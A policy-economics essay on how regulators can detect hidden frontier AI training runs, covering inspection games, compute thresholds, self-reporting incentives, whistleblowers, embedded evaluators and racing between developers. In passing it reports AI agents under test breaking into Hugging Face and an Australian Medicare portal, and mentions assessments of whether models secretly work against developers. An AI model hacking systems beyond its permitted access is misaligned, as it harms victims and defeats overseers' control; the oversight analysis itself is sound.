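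In Kuhle's basic game, nothing happens until both sides are willing to proceed. If one side can set the timing alone, its chance of winning equals the accuracy of its own signals, whatever the other side knows. If both sides' signals are right two times in three, setting the timing raises that side's chance from a half to two thirds. The developer has this advantage at first, because it decides when to start a run, and the regulator has it when choosing when to visit. The comparison is loose, because most developers would rather be left alone than outwit an inspector, but it explains why regulators should announce how often they inspect and not reveal where.

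### Paying the inspectors

Governments short of staff may use private inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited auditors for chip exports, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology. The way the government pays these auditors affects how thoroughly they inspect.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must hire one. A thorough regulator spends more than a lax one, and companies know which kind they have hired before they decide how safely to work. Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch fails to reward thoroughness in this model, because a company that faces a thorough regulator behaves well and leaves no violations to catch. The thorough regulator therefore earns no bounty to cover its extra spending, and in time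 only lax ones remain.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught. Suppose the payment is g, thoroughness costs a regulator 1, a thorough regulator misses nothing, and a lax one's failure comes to light with probability u. The thorough regulator earns g − 1 and the lax one g(1 − u), so thoroughness pays if g is more than 1/u. The government has to pay more than 2 if half of all failures come to light, and more than 10 if only a tenth do. It therefore still needs some ability to discover hidden runs itself. Generous payments can also lead to too much regulation where the risks are small, because thorough regulators slow down companies that were doing little harm.

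### False alarms

Most sites will have nothing to hide, and this affects how much an alarm is worth. Suppose that 1 per cent of sites hide a training run, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 sites, 10 hide a run and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15 per cent.

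A flag is a good reason to inspect a site but not to fine it automatically, since a regulator that fined every flagged site would be wrong more than five times out of six. With a flag, an inspection has a 15 per cent chance of finding something, and its average benefit of about 0.77 exceeds its cost of 0.5. Without a flag, the chance is about 0.1 per cent and an inspection isn't worth making.

In the inspection game, even this mediocre detector would cut the share of developers who hide a run from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. At that rate one flag in ten is right, which leaves the regulator indifferent about inspecting a flagged site. The regulator visits about 15 per cent of the flagged sites and none of the others. This calculation leaves out the cost of the detector, but a power meter is cheap compared with a data centre.

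Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to confirm each flag would raise the share of flags that are correct from 15 to about 77 per cent, if the two detectors' errors were independent. Two meters on the same cable would not achieve this, because a machine that wrongly triggered one would also trigger the other. Combining a power reading with a purchase record might achieve it.

Continuous monitoring multiplies false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period means nearly three false alarms per site per day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also judged whole days of readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

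### How well compute tracks danger

Even if regulators could count FLOP exactly, the count would be an imperfect guide to risk. More computation generally produces a more capable model, which is why legislators use it to decide which developers have extra duties. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

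Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, according to Ansari. So experts disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Some recommend raising the European Union's from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers only the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that thresholds will have to fall to keep covering the same dangerous abilities. In their comparison, the four proposals that set a strict limit on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The right choice depends on whether the regulator worries more about abilities nobody has seen before or about known abilities coming to require less compute.

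Monitoring is much better suited to the first worry. At a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take about two and a half years at the speed assumed earlier, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a month. As training methods become more efficient, dangerous runs will shrink towards a size that outsiders can't detect.

Computation after the main training run also matters more than it used to. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation but can change what a model does. A model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A developer that has a model try a problem 100 times and keeps the best answer uses 100 times as much computation on that problem but adds nothing to the training total. Ansari finds that researchers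 have hardly begun to work out how to regulate this kind of computation.

This gap is serious when companies use models internally. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed distinguishes training from inference, which it treats as harmless. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were models under test, so a detector that correctly found no training would have missed them. Compute monitoring can show a regulator that a company has probably made a powerful new model, but the company's internal use of that model looks, from outside, much like serving customers.

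Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which developers to visit, but it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous. The case for monitoring rests more on these visits than on the FLOP count, because an inspector who visits after a large run can check what a release test misses, such as how well the developer protects the weights.

### Privacy, secrecy and power

The methods differ in what they expose. A power meter produces one number every half second and reveals almost nothing about a company's work. Cloud records show who is buying computation and how much, which rivals would like to know. Training transcripts contain the data and methods that a developer's business depends on. Shavit proposes using hashes and jointly trusted computers to keep these confidential, but Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Any central store of such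 records would also attract the thieves that developers are supposed to protect their models from.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as a register of chips. Established companies might use their influence over the rules to keep out smaller rivals and academic researchers. If governments could switch chips off remotely, a few chip-producing countries would have power over everyone else's computing, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist this. These objections are weaker against a system that only observes than against one that can shut down a data centre.

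The objections are stronger when monitoring affects more people. Shavit excluded personal computers on principle, because policing them would mean surveilling ordinary citizens. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Metering the power of perhaps a thousand industrial sites, and inspecting a few of them, seems a modest intrusion if hidden development could do serious harm. Logging the activity of every AI chip is much harder to justify while the technology is unproven.

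But if thresholds fall, there will be many more sites to monitor. The same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and many of them will belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Each reduction in the threshold adds more sites that comply with the rules than sites that break them, so both intrusion and false alarms increase. At some point it becomes cheaper for a regulator to get developers to disclose their training runs than to look for them.

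## When developers report their own hidden development

A developer knows far more about its training runs than a regulator could learn from satellites, power meters or inspectors. Self-reporting means telling the regulator about a training run, internal use or incident it has not observed. A report can arrive early, requires little of the regulator, and can cover things no meter records, such as how well the developer protects a model's weights. But a developer that gains from secrecy needs a reason to report.

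A self-report goes to the regulator, whether or not the public ever hears of it. This differs from a voluntary announcement, such as OpenAI's that an internal model had disproved the Erdős conjecture, where the company chose when to publicise its hidden work and how much to say. A government can make self-reports compulsory by requiring developers to register training runs. Anthropic (2023) proposed a confidential registry in comments to a US government agency. Before training began, the developer would enter the model's specifications, the computers it would use, the expected completion date and its safety plans. However, a registry contains only what developers enter, so it does not reveal unregistered runs. In an outside audit, someone other than the developer gathers the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for third-party assessment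 of safety and security practices at the leading companies.

Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it why that use is safe. Some of the report, such as signs of threats from the company's own staff, would go to regulators in confidence and be left out of the public summary.

### When reporting pays

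Take the developer in the running example that builds a system only for internal use, and suppose again that the law requires developers to declare large training runs. Reporting brings a burden j, which includes the time spent answering questions and any precautions the regulator demands once it knows about the run. A developer that reports earns 3 − j. One that hides expects 3 − 22q, as before, where q is the chance of early detection. The developer therefore reports only if

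j ≤ q(W + F) = 22q.

| Burden of reporting (j) | Detection probability needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 13.6% |

If reporting means taking precautions that cost 2, the developer will report only if q, the chance of detection, is at least about 9 per cent. If it means stopping development altogether, the burden is 3 and q must be at least about 14 per cent. The developer would rather abandon the project than report it if the burden is more than 3. Nobody reports when there is no chance of detection, however light the burden.

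Reporting is most useful when q lies between those two figures. When q is 10 per cent, a developer with no lawful way to continue hides its run and expects to earn 0.8, and the public loses 5 if nobody finds the run. If the developer can report the run and continue with precautions, it earns 1, so it reports and the public loses nothing. But a regulator can easily undo this by asking for too much. If the burden is 2.5 instead of 2 at the same q, the developer hides its run again.

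The condition is easier to meet for a developer that plans to release its model, since releasing an undeclared model proves there was an undeclared run. Registration therefore works fairly well for future products without much monitoring. For models that a company never means to sell, the probability of detection, q, has to come from another source.

### A certain payment instead of a possible fine

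A regulator can also charge developers for what they report and still get reports. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from Becker's offender, who breaks the law if the gain is at least qF, the probability of being caught (q) times the fine (F). They then let offenders confess, pay a sum r that is smaller than the fine, and avoid inspection. Offenders confess if r is no more than qF. If the regulator sets r equal to qF, offenders lose the same amount on average as before, so the same people break the law. But they all confess, so inspectors need to visit only those who stay silent.

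With q = 0.2 and F = 15, the payment is 3. (In this model an offender who is caught keeps the gain, as in the case of discovery after the event. If the regulator would also have stopped the run, the developer stands to lose 22, and the payment could be as high as 4.4.)

Suppose there are 100 developers whose gains from an offence are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the 40 with gains above 3 break the law. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 20 of the 100 at a cost of 0.5 each, catches 8 of the 40 offenders on average, and fines them 15 each, or 120 in total. With self-reporting, the 40 offenders pay 3 each, also 120 in total. The regulator then inspects only 12 of the other 60, which saves 4 in inspection costs.

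All 60 silent developers in this example are innocent, but the regulator has to keep inspecting a fifth of them. If it stops because the visits never find anything, developers no longer have a reason to confess, and they stop reporting. So the regulator again has to commit to its inspection rate.

Kaplow and Shavell find that when offenders can confess, some inspection is always worth its cost, even if inspections are so expensive that a regulator without self-reporting would do best not to inspect at all. With no inspections, the payment for confessing is zero and every offender confesses. A small increase in the chance of inspection, q, then deters some offences, while almost no offenders stay silent and have to be inspected. Confession also suits offenders who dislike risk, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a larger penalty. A government can also threaten to imprison people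 who conceal offences without having to do so, because offenders confess.

Reporting is more valuable to the regulator when inspections are poor. If an inspection misses half of all violations, the payment has to fall to 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5. To keep the payment at 3, the regulator must inspect 40 per cent of the developers that do not report, and it then saves twice as much on each developer that does.

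The scheme costs money to run, because the regulator has to process a payment from every offender instead of only from those it catches. In the example, each confession saves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in inspections and creates an extra payment four times in five, so the saving disappears if processing a payment costs more than 0.125. This hardly matters for frontier AI, because there are few developers and the main benefit is early warning. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill helps to limit the damage. Similarly, a report that leads to precautions on a careless training run spares the public a loss of 5, far more than the 0.1 saved on inspections.

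### Half-confessions and silence

A developer might admit a small violation to draw attention away from a large one. Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to inspect people who confess to minor offences too, though less often than those who report nothing. If the payment for the worst offence is 3 and the payment for offence i is rᵢ, the right inspection rate is

(3 − rᵢ) / (15 − rᵢ).

Suppose the penalty is 1 for admitting that a run was registered late and 3 for admitting careless internal use. The regulator inspects one in five of the developers who report nothing, one in seven of those who admit only late registration, and none of those who admit careless use. A careless developer that admits only to registering late pays 1 and has a one-in-seven chance of paying another 14, which averages 3 in total. Admitting the careless use would also have cost it 3, so it gains nothing by admitting only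 part of what it did. The same reasoning applies to a company that registers a run at a tenth of its real size.

Reporting saves regulators work only by reducing inspections. Kaplow and Shavell point out that where officers watch everybody, as police do at a roadside, a confession doesn't reduce the number of officers needed. Likewise, a data centre needs a power meter whatever its operator reports. A declaration can still explain an alarm from the meter, which lets inspectors go instead to sites where nobody declared anything.

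In real life many offenders stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing is often too small, that some people underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. The last group is a serious problem here. Suppose half of all developers rent chips from a cloud company and face a q of 30 per cent, while the other half own their data centres and face 10 per cent. At a payment of 3, those that rent confess because they would otherwise expect to lose 4.5, but those that own stay silent because they expect to lose only 1.5. A payment of 1.5 would persuade both groups to confess, but the developers that rent, which the regulator is more likely to catch, would then pay half as much.

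In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl study offenders who learn their own chance of being caught only after the offence. Being able to confess then works like an option, which they can use if that chance turns out to be high. If the chances are spread evenly, the best discount for confessing gets smaller as offenders differ more. With other distributions, some effects favour a larger discount, so there is no general rule for setting it.

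### What a regulator can infer from silence

Under some conditions, companies will disclose information to a regulator without fines or inspections. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, about sellers and the quality of their goods. Suppose five developers have released models that will probably do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of harm, and each knows its own model's figure from testing. A developer can prove its result or keep quiet, but it can't fake one. The regulator charges each developer for the harm the regulator expects its model to do.

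If all five keep quiet, each pays the average of 3. The developers with results of 1 and 2 would pay less by publishing, so they do. The average for the remaining three is now 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes. That raises the average to 4.5, and the developer with a 4 publishes too. Only the developer with the worst result, a 5, is left, and its silence reveals that result. Economists call this unravelling.

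In 1985, Ronald Dye explained that companies nevertheless keep so much to themselves because outsiders often don't know whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose only half of all developers have tested their models, and a developer can't prove that it hasn't. The untested models do harm of 3 on average. The charge for silence is then about 3.4, and developers with results of 4 and 5 keep quiet because outsiders can't tell them from those that never ran the test. If nine developers in ten have tested, the charge rises to about 4.3 and only those with a 5 stay silent. A government can therefore make silence more revealing by requiring all developers to run the test, even before it requires any of them to publish the result.

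A hidden training run resembles Dye's case, but disclosure is even harder to get. In his model, a company with nothing to disclose looks average, so companies with good news want to stand out. But to a regulator looking for hidden runs, a company without one is the best case, so no developer with a hidden run has good news to disclose. Suppose one silent company in ten is hiding a run that would do harm of 5, and the other nine are hiding nothing. The average harm from a silent company is then 0.5, so every developer hiding a run looks less harmful if it stays silent.

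Unravelling would return if companies without secret training runs could prove they had none. An honest company would then do so to avoid suspicion, and the rest would stand out. But to prove that it has not trained a model, a company must account for every chip it owns or rents, and nobody has finished building the technology for that. Grossman and Milgrom's argument fits much better once the regulator knows that a model exists. If a company has announced an internal model but refuses to show how it tested the model, the regulator can reasonably assume the worst, unless the company has a plausible innocent reason to keep the results confidential.

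### Penalties for false statements

A law could also require an executive at every company with enough chips to sign a yearly statement listing the company's large training runs, or stating that there were none. To hide a run, a company would then have to lie rather than just stay silent. This would make punishment easier if the run were discovered, though it wouldn't make discovery more likely. A prosecutor would need to show only that the statement was false and that the signatory knew it.

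Regulators also need to check reports about runs they already know about, because a developer that expects no check can meet its reporting duty with a false report. A developer that has declared its run can save 2 by claiming precautions it did not take. If the penalty for a false claim is 15, the regulator has to expose at least 2/15 of such claims, or about 13 per cent, to deter them. The chance of a check on precautions therefore has to be somewhat higher than the 9 per cent that led the developer to declare the run.

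A company should face a much higher penalty for lying than for the conduct it admits. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, a false report carries the highest possible sanction and a true one carries nothing beyond the announced payment. But honest early estimates of a model's abilities are often wrong, and if every error risked the maximum fine, companies would report as little and as vaguely as possible. It is safer to apply the penalty to false statements about facts that a company can get right, such as dates, the size of a training run and who had access.

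### Employees who speak out

Many people have to know about a large training run, and any of them can tell the regulator. Suppose 100 employees know of a hidden run and each has one chance in a thousand of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent,

which is already enough to make the company report it at a burden of 2. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore be the cheapest way to raise q. An employee can also describe poor security or ignored warnings, which no amount of chip counting would reveal.

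The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that employees act independently, since one dismissal can frighten all 100 at once. OpenAI's history suggests how companies can influence the odds. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that it had prevented staff from alerting the authorities to risks and had made them waive their federal right to compensation for doing so, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. The company replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had removed clauses that required departing employees to keep silent and let the company take back stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

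In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees' willingness to talk depends more on what they believe about the dismissals than on the company's actual motive.

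Some warnings that a regulator would want stay inside the company. Two OpenAI employees told executives by e-mail that nobody was properly supervising the newest models during tests, and managers gave instructions to finish testing as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's summary of New York Times reporting, adds that no extra safeguards followed, according to the two employees. The warning would have been valuable to a regulator at the time, but the public learned of it only after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

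A legal right to speak to the regulator would have to override confidentiality agreements, and staff would need to know which office to call. Even if nobody used the right, it would give companies a reason to report themselves, because a company that expects an employee to talk does better to report first, while it can still get a reduced penalty for confessing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

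Outside evaluators can check a developer's reports if they can see what the developer sees. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined the two companies in signing a voluntary White House document that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that both companies and evaluators thought the science of evaluation was far from being able to guarantee how AI systems behave.

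The most revealing assessment so far began before the pledge. METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises what METR published on 5 November about three unreleased models. Their training had ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so the public learned of three hidden training runs from an evaluator within about four months of their completion.

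METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic was entitled to remove anything non-public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that details of what drives the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His argument is a serious reason to keep the details from rivals, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

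METR also checked one of Anthropic's own reports in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the sort of error to expect in self-reports, even from a company acting in good faith. The overall risk assessment may be right while the judgment that triggers further duties is doubtful, and only someone with access to private data can notice.

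OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce at OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is more of a consultant than an auditor, because it analyses models during training mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

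The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They take no payment. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for such talks approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise a concern about the company with them in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that no assessor can read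 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such work do not yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Publication is the larger difficulty for a regulator that wants to learn about hidden models. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms do not provide for sending them to any government. An evaluator could therefore find a serious fault in a hidden model without raising q, the regulator's chance of finding out.

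Some terms for outside evaluators are better designed. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, one of which bars OpenAI from demanding cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. A visible refusal helps the public because, as Grossman and Milgrom argued, people know that something is being withheld and can draw conclusions from that. How much they can conclude depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons. If it removes trade secrets from every report, readers learn little from one more gap.

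Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors may investigate. It cites the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, whose three investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but agrees that the programme does not fulfil the September pledge. Both points seem right, since a pilot with published limits is more informative than a company's word alone but much weaker than an inspection.

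Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has promised it access like an employee's. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. A government could settle most of these disputes by choosing and paying the evaluators and receiving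 the full report itself.

### A late report to Australia

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted a series of similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website, which ITPro mentions. The site, a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

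The government therefore heard of the incident ten to fourteen weeks after it happened. For at least the first month, OpenAI did not know about it either. A duty to report within a set number of days of discovery would not have shortened that period, but better logs and monitoring might have. A deadline could have shortened the delay between OpenAI's discovery and its report, which was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out.

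A company can have good reasons to wait before reporting. It has to establish what its agents did, and a report that names the wrong system or exaggerates the damage is unhelpful. It is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI spent the time checking these facts. But if it had sent a preliminary report on the first day and corrected it later, the Australian authorities could have secured the portal and preserved their own records while the investigation continued.

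A company can also benefit from delaying its confession. Suppose it can confess for 3 at any time, and there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the government finds out first and fines it 15. Waiting a month raises the expected payment from 3 to 3.6, and the company may think the delay is worth the extra 0.6. If the price of confessing rises by 1 each month, waiting a month raises the expected payment by 1.55. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that, in police investigations, the reduction for confessing should be large while the police have little evidence and small once they have nearly solved the case. With a fine of 15, the reduction should be 12 when the chance of being caught is 20 per cent and 3 when it is 80 per cent.

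In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public first, and OpenAI identified itself within a day of tracing the agents. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they are what we would expect if companies report faster when someone else is already looking.

### Punishment and candour

Many engineers would object that if an honest account of an accident can be used as evidence against its author, staff will stop writing things down, managers will prefer not to ask, and the company will lose the records it needs to learn from its mistakes. Company lawyers will have noticed that the e-mails about poorly supervised tests are now in the newspapers. They will also have noticed that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control.

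The objection is partly right, and Kaplow and Shavell's scheme does not resolve it. The scheme assumes that offenders know what they did and can't affect their probability of being caught, but a developer can lower that probability by keeping poor records. If missing logs prevent inspectors from proving half of the violations they otherwise would, the expected fine falls from 3 to 1.5, and the developer has no reason to confess if the fine for confessing is more than 1.5.

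One remedy is to punish missing records. To cancel the advantage, an inspector who finds the logs missing must be able to impose the full 15, as if the logs had shown the worst. That is harsh, but it is fair if the law lists the required logs in advance and computers produce them automatically. A gap is then more suspicious than ordinary silence, because the regulator knows the logs should exist. Automatic transcripts of agents' actions also make the system less dependent on what nervous employees choose to write in emails.

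The regulator can also demand less from developers that report. In the running example, it can waive the fine and require only the precautions from a developer that declares its run. The burden is then 2, a q of 9 per cent is enough, and the full sanction of 15 falls only on developers that conceal their runs. This is probably the best rule for undeclared training runs, because the public needs care from the developer, and the precautions provide it.

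Accidents are harder to deal with. If a company can always escape punishment by reporting promptly, it has less reason to prevent them, which is why Kaplow and Shavell make those who confess pay the full expected sanction. But a company often doesn't know what its agents have done until it looks, and a heavy penalty for reporting discourages looking. A reasonable compromise would waive the regulator's fine for a prompt and complete report but leave victims free to claim for their losses. The company would still lose money if an accident harmed someone, and would lose much more if it hid the accident. It would pay nothing for reporting a near miss, in which nobody suffered a loss.

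### Joining a reporting scheme

All of this assumes that a developer is subject to the scheme. A company may be able to move its work to another country, a government can decline to take part, and the White House document is voluntary. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* addresses the choice of whether to join. It is a weak source, an unsigned draft that the discussion site LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written by language models, but its algebra is simple enough to check. For the scheme to work, a developer must gain more by following the rules than by secretly breaking them, and more by joining than by staying out.

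The size of the fine affects these two conditions in opposite ways. In the terms of the running example, suppose membership brings a benefit B, such as access to a large market, and that the regulator wrongly sanctions an honest member with probability f. A developer that intends to be honest joins only if

B ≥ j + fF.

With j = 2, f = 5 per cent and F = 15, membership has to be worth at least 2.75 for an honest developer to join. If the fine doubles to 30, it has to be worth at least 3.5. The larger fine deters cheating among members but keeps some honest developers away. Better detection also deters cheating, and it doesn't discourage honest developers from joining unless it brings more false accusations. Reducing false accusations both deters cheating and makes honest developers more willing to join. A scheme with no sanctions, like the White House document, is easy to join but also easy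 to disregard.

The draft also assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the scheme covers more of the world's AI capacity. With its invented numbers, honest developers join only if the scheme already covers more than 36 per cent of that capacity. Below that level, each developer waits for the others, and the scheme may never start even though all of them would like it to succeed. A developer that reports its runs and takes precautions while its rivals do neither may also fall behind them.

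## Hidden progress between rival developers

A developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such coordination is difficult.

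Companies, like regulators, usually learn about a rival's model only when the rival releases it. If a rival breaks an understanding to go slowly, a company can't fine it but can speed up in response, which requires no law or proof in court. By the time the company finds out, though, the rival may have gained a permanent lead.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this problem with two companies. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company's capability exceeds the safety level, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard is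 the rate at which disasters arrive, so a hazard of 0.2 means about an 18 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time.

A company's profit grows at the rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed forever. Pacing means that both companies keep exactly level with safety, so they advance at speed g and never face any risk. (If one company is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, provided that the leader is not too far above the safety level.)

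Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5, the hazard is 0.2 at any distance above safety, and both companies discount future profits at a rate r = 0.5. If they start level with each other and with safety, then, as a multiple of the profit they are earning at the start,

pacing pays 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5,

racing pays 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.2) = 1 / (0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 2.

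Both companies prefer pacing together to racing together, because racing would make their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 and expose them to a hazard of 0.2. But if one company is going to race, the other races too, because slowing down alone to the speed of safety would reduce its profit growth by (1 − g)α = 0.3 and avoid a hazard of at most 0.2. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects of the other.

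The model's cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.3. Below 0.1, companies race because the danger is too small to make them stop. Above 0.3, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival didn't. When the hazard increases with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

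### The deployment lag

So far, each company has seen the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then introduce a deployment lag L, the time between reaching a capability internally and its becoming visible outside. A model earns profits and creates risk only when the company deploys it, and the rival learns of it at the same moment. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag, because slowing down does not make a company safer if its rival is racing. Whether pacing can also last depends on the effective hazard, as their Proposition 4 states:

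| Effective hazard | In the example | Can joint pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Not with any lag |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.3 | Only if L is no more than a critical lag, L* |
| At least (1 − g)α | 0.3 or more | With any lag |

In the middle case, each company paces until it has raced itself or seen signs that its rival has, and then it races forever. A company that secretly goes to full speed therefore gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time for a time L, until the rival responds. Once the rival races too, both advance at the same speed, so the first company keeps a lead of L(1 − g) until a disaster occurs.

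The payoff from breaking away has two parts in the example, counted from the day the company deploys its first secretly accelerated model. While the rival is still pacing, the company expects (1 − e^(−0.3L))/0.3. After that it is in a race, which is worth 2 if the companies are level. Its lead raises its profits, while discounting and the chance that disaster has already struck reduce the value of this part to 2e^(−0.3L). Together,

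breaking away pays 3.33 − 1.33e^(−0.3L).

With no lag, breaking away is worth 2, the same as racing from the start and clearly less than the 2.5 from pacing. At L = 1 it is worth 2.35, still less than pacing. At L = 2 it is worth 2.60, so each company would break away. Breaking away and pacing are worth the same when e^(−0.3L) = 0.625, which gives L* ≈ 1.57. At that lag, the company that breaks away leads by about 0.78 units of capability, and its profits are 37 per cent higher than they would be against a rival that had kept up.

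Without a lag, pacing can last whenever the companies prefer it to racing. With a lag longer than 1.57, they would still both do better by pacing, and they know it, but neither can rely on the other. The critical lag is very sensitive to the danger:

| Hazard | Critical lag (L*) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 3.05 |
| 0.30 | No limit |

If the hazard is 0.3, even a rival that never found out would not tempt a company to race, because the disaster would also end the company's own profits. Hidden progress therefore does most harm to cooperation when the risk is moderate. (When the hazard rises with distance, it may eventually exceed the upper cutoff although the effective hazard is below it. Proposition 4 does not fully cover that case. Pacing is still impossible if breaking away pays more, but there is no guarantee that it lasts if breaking away pays less.)

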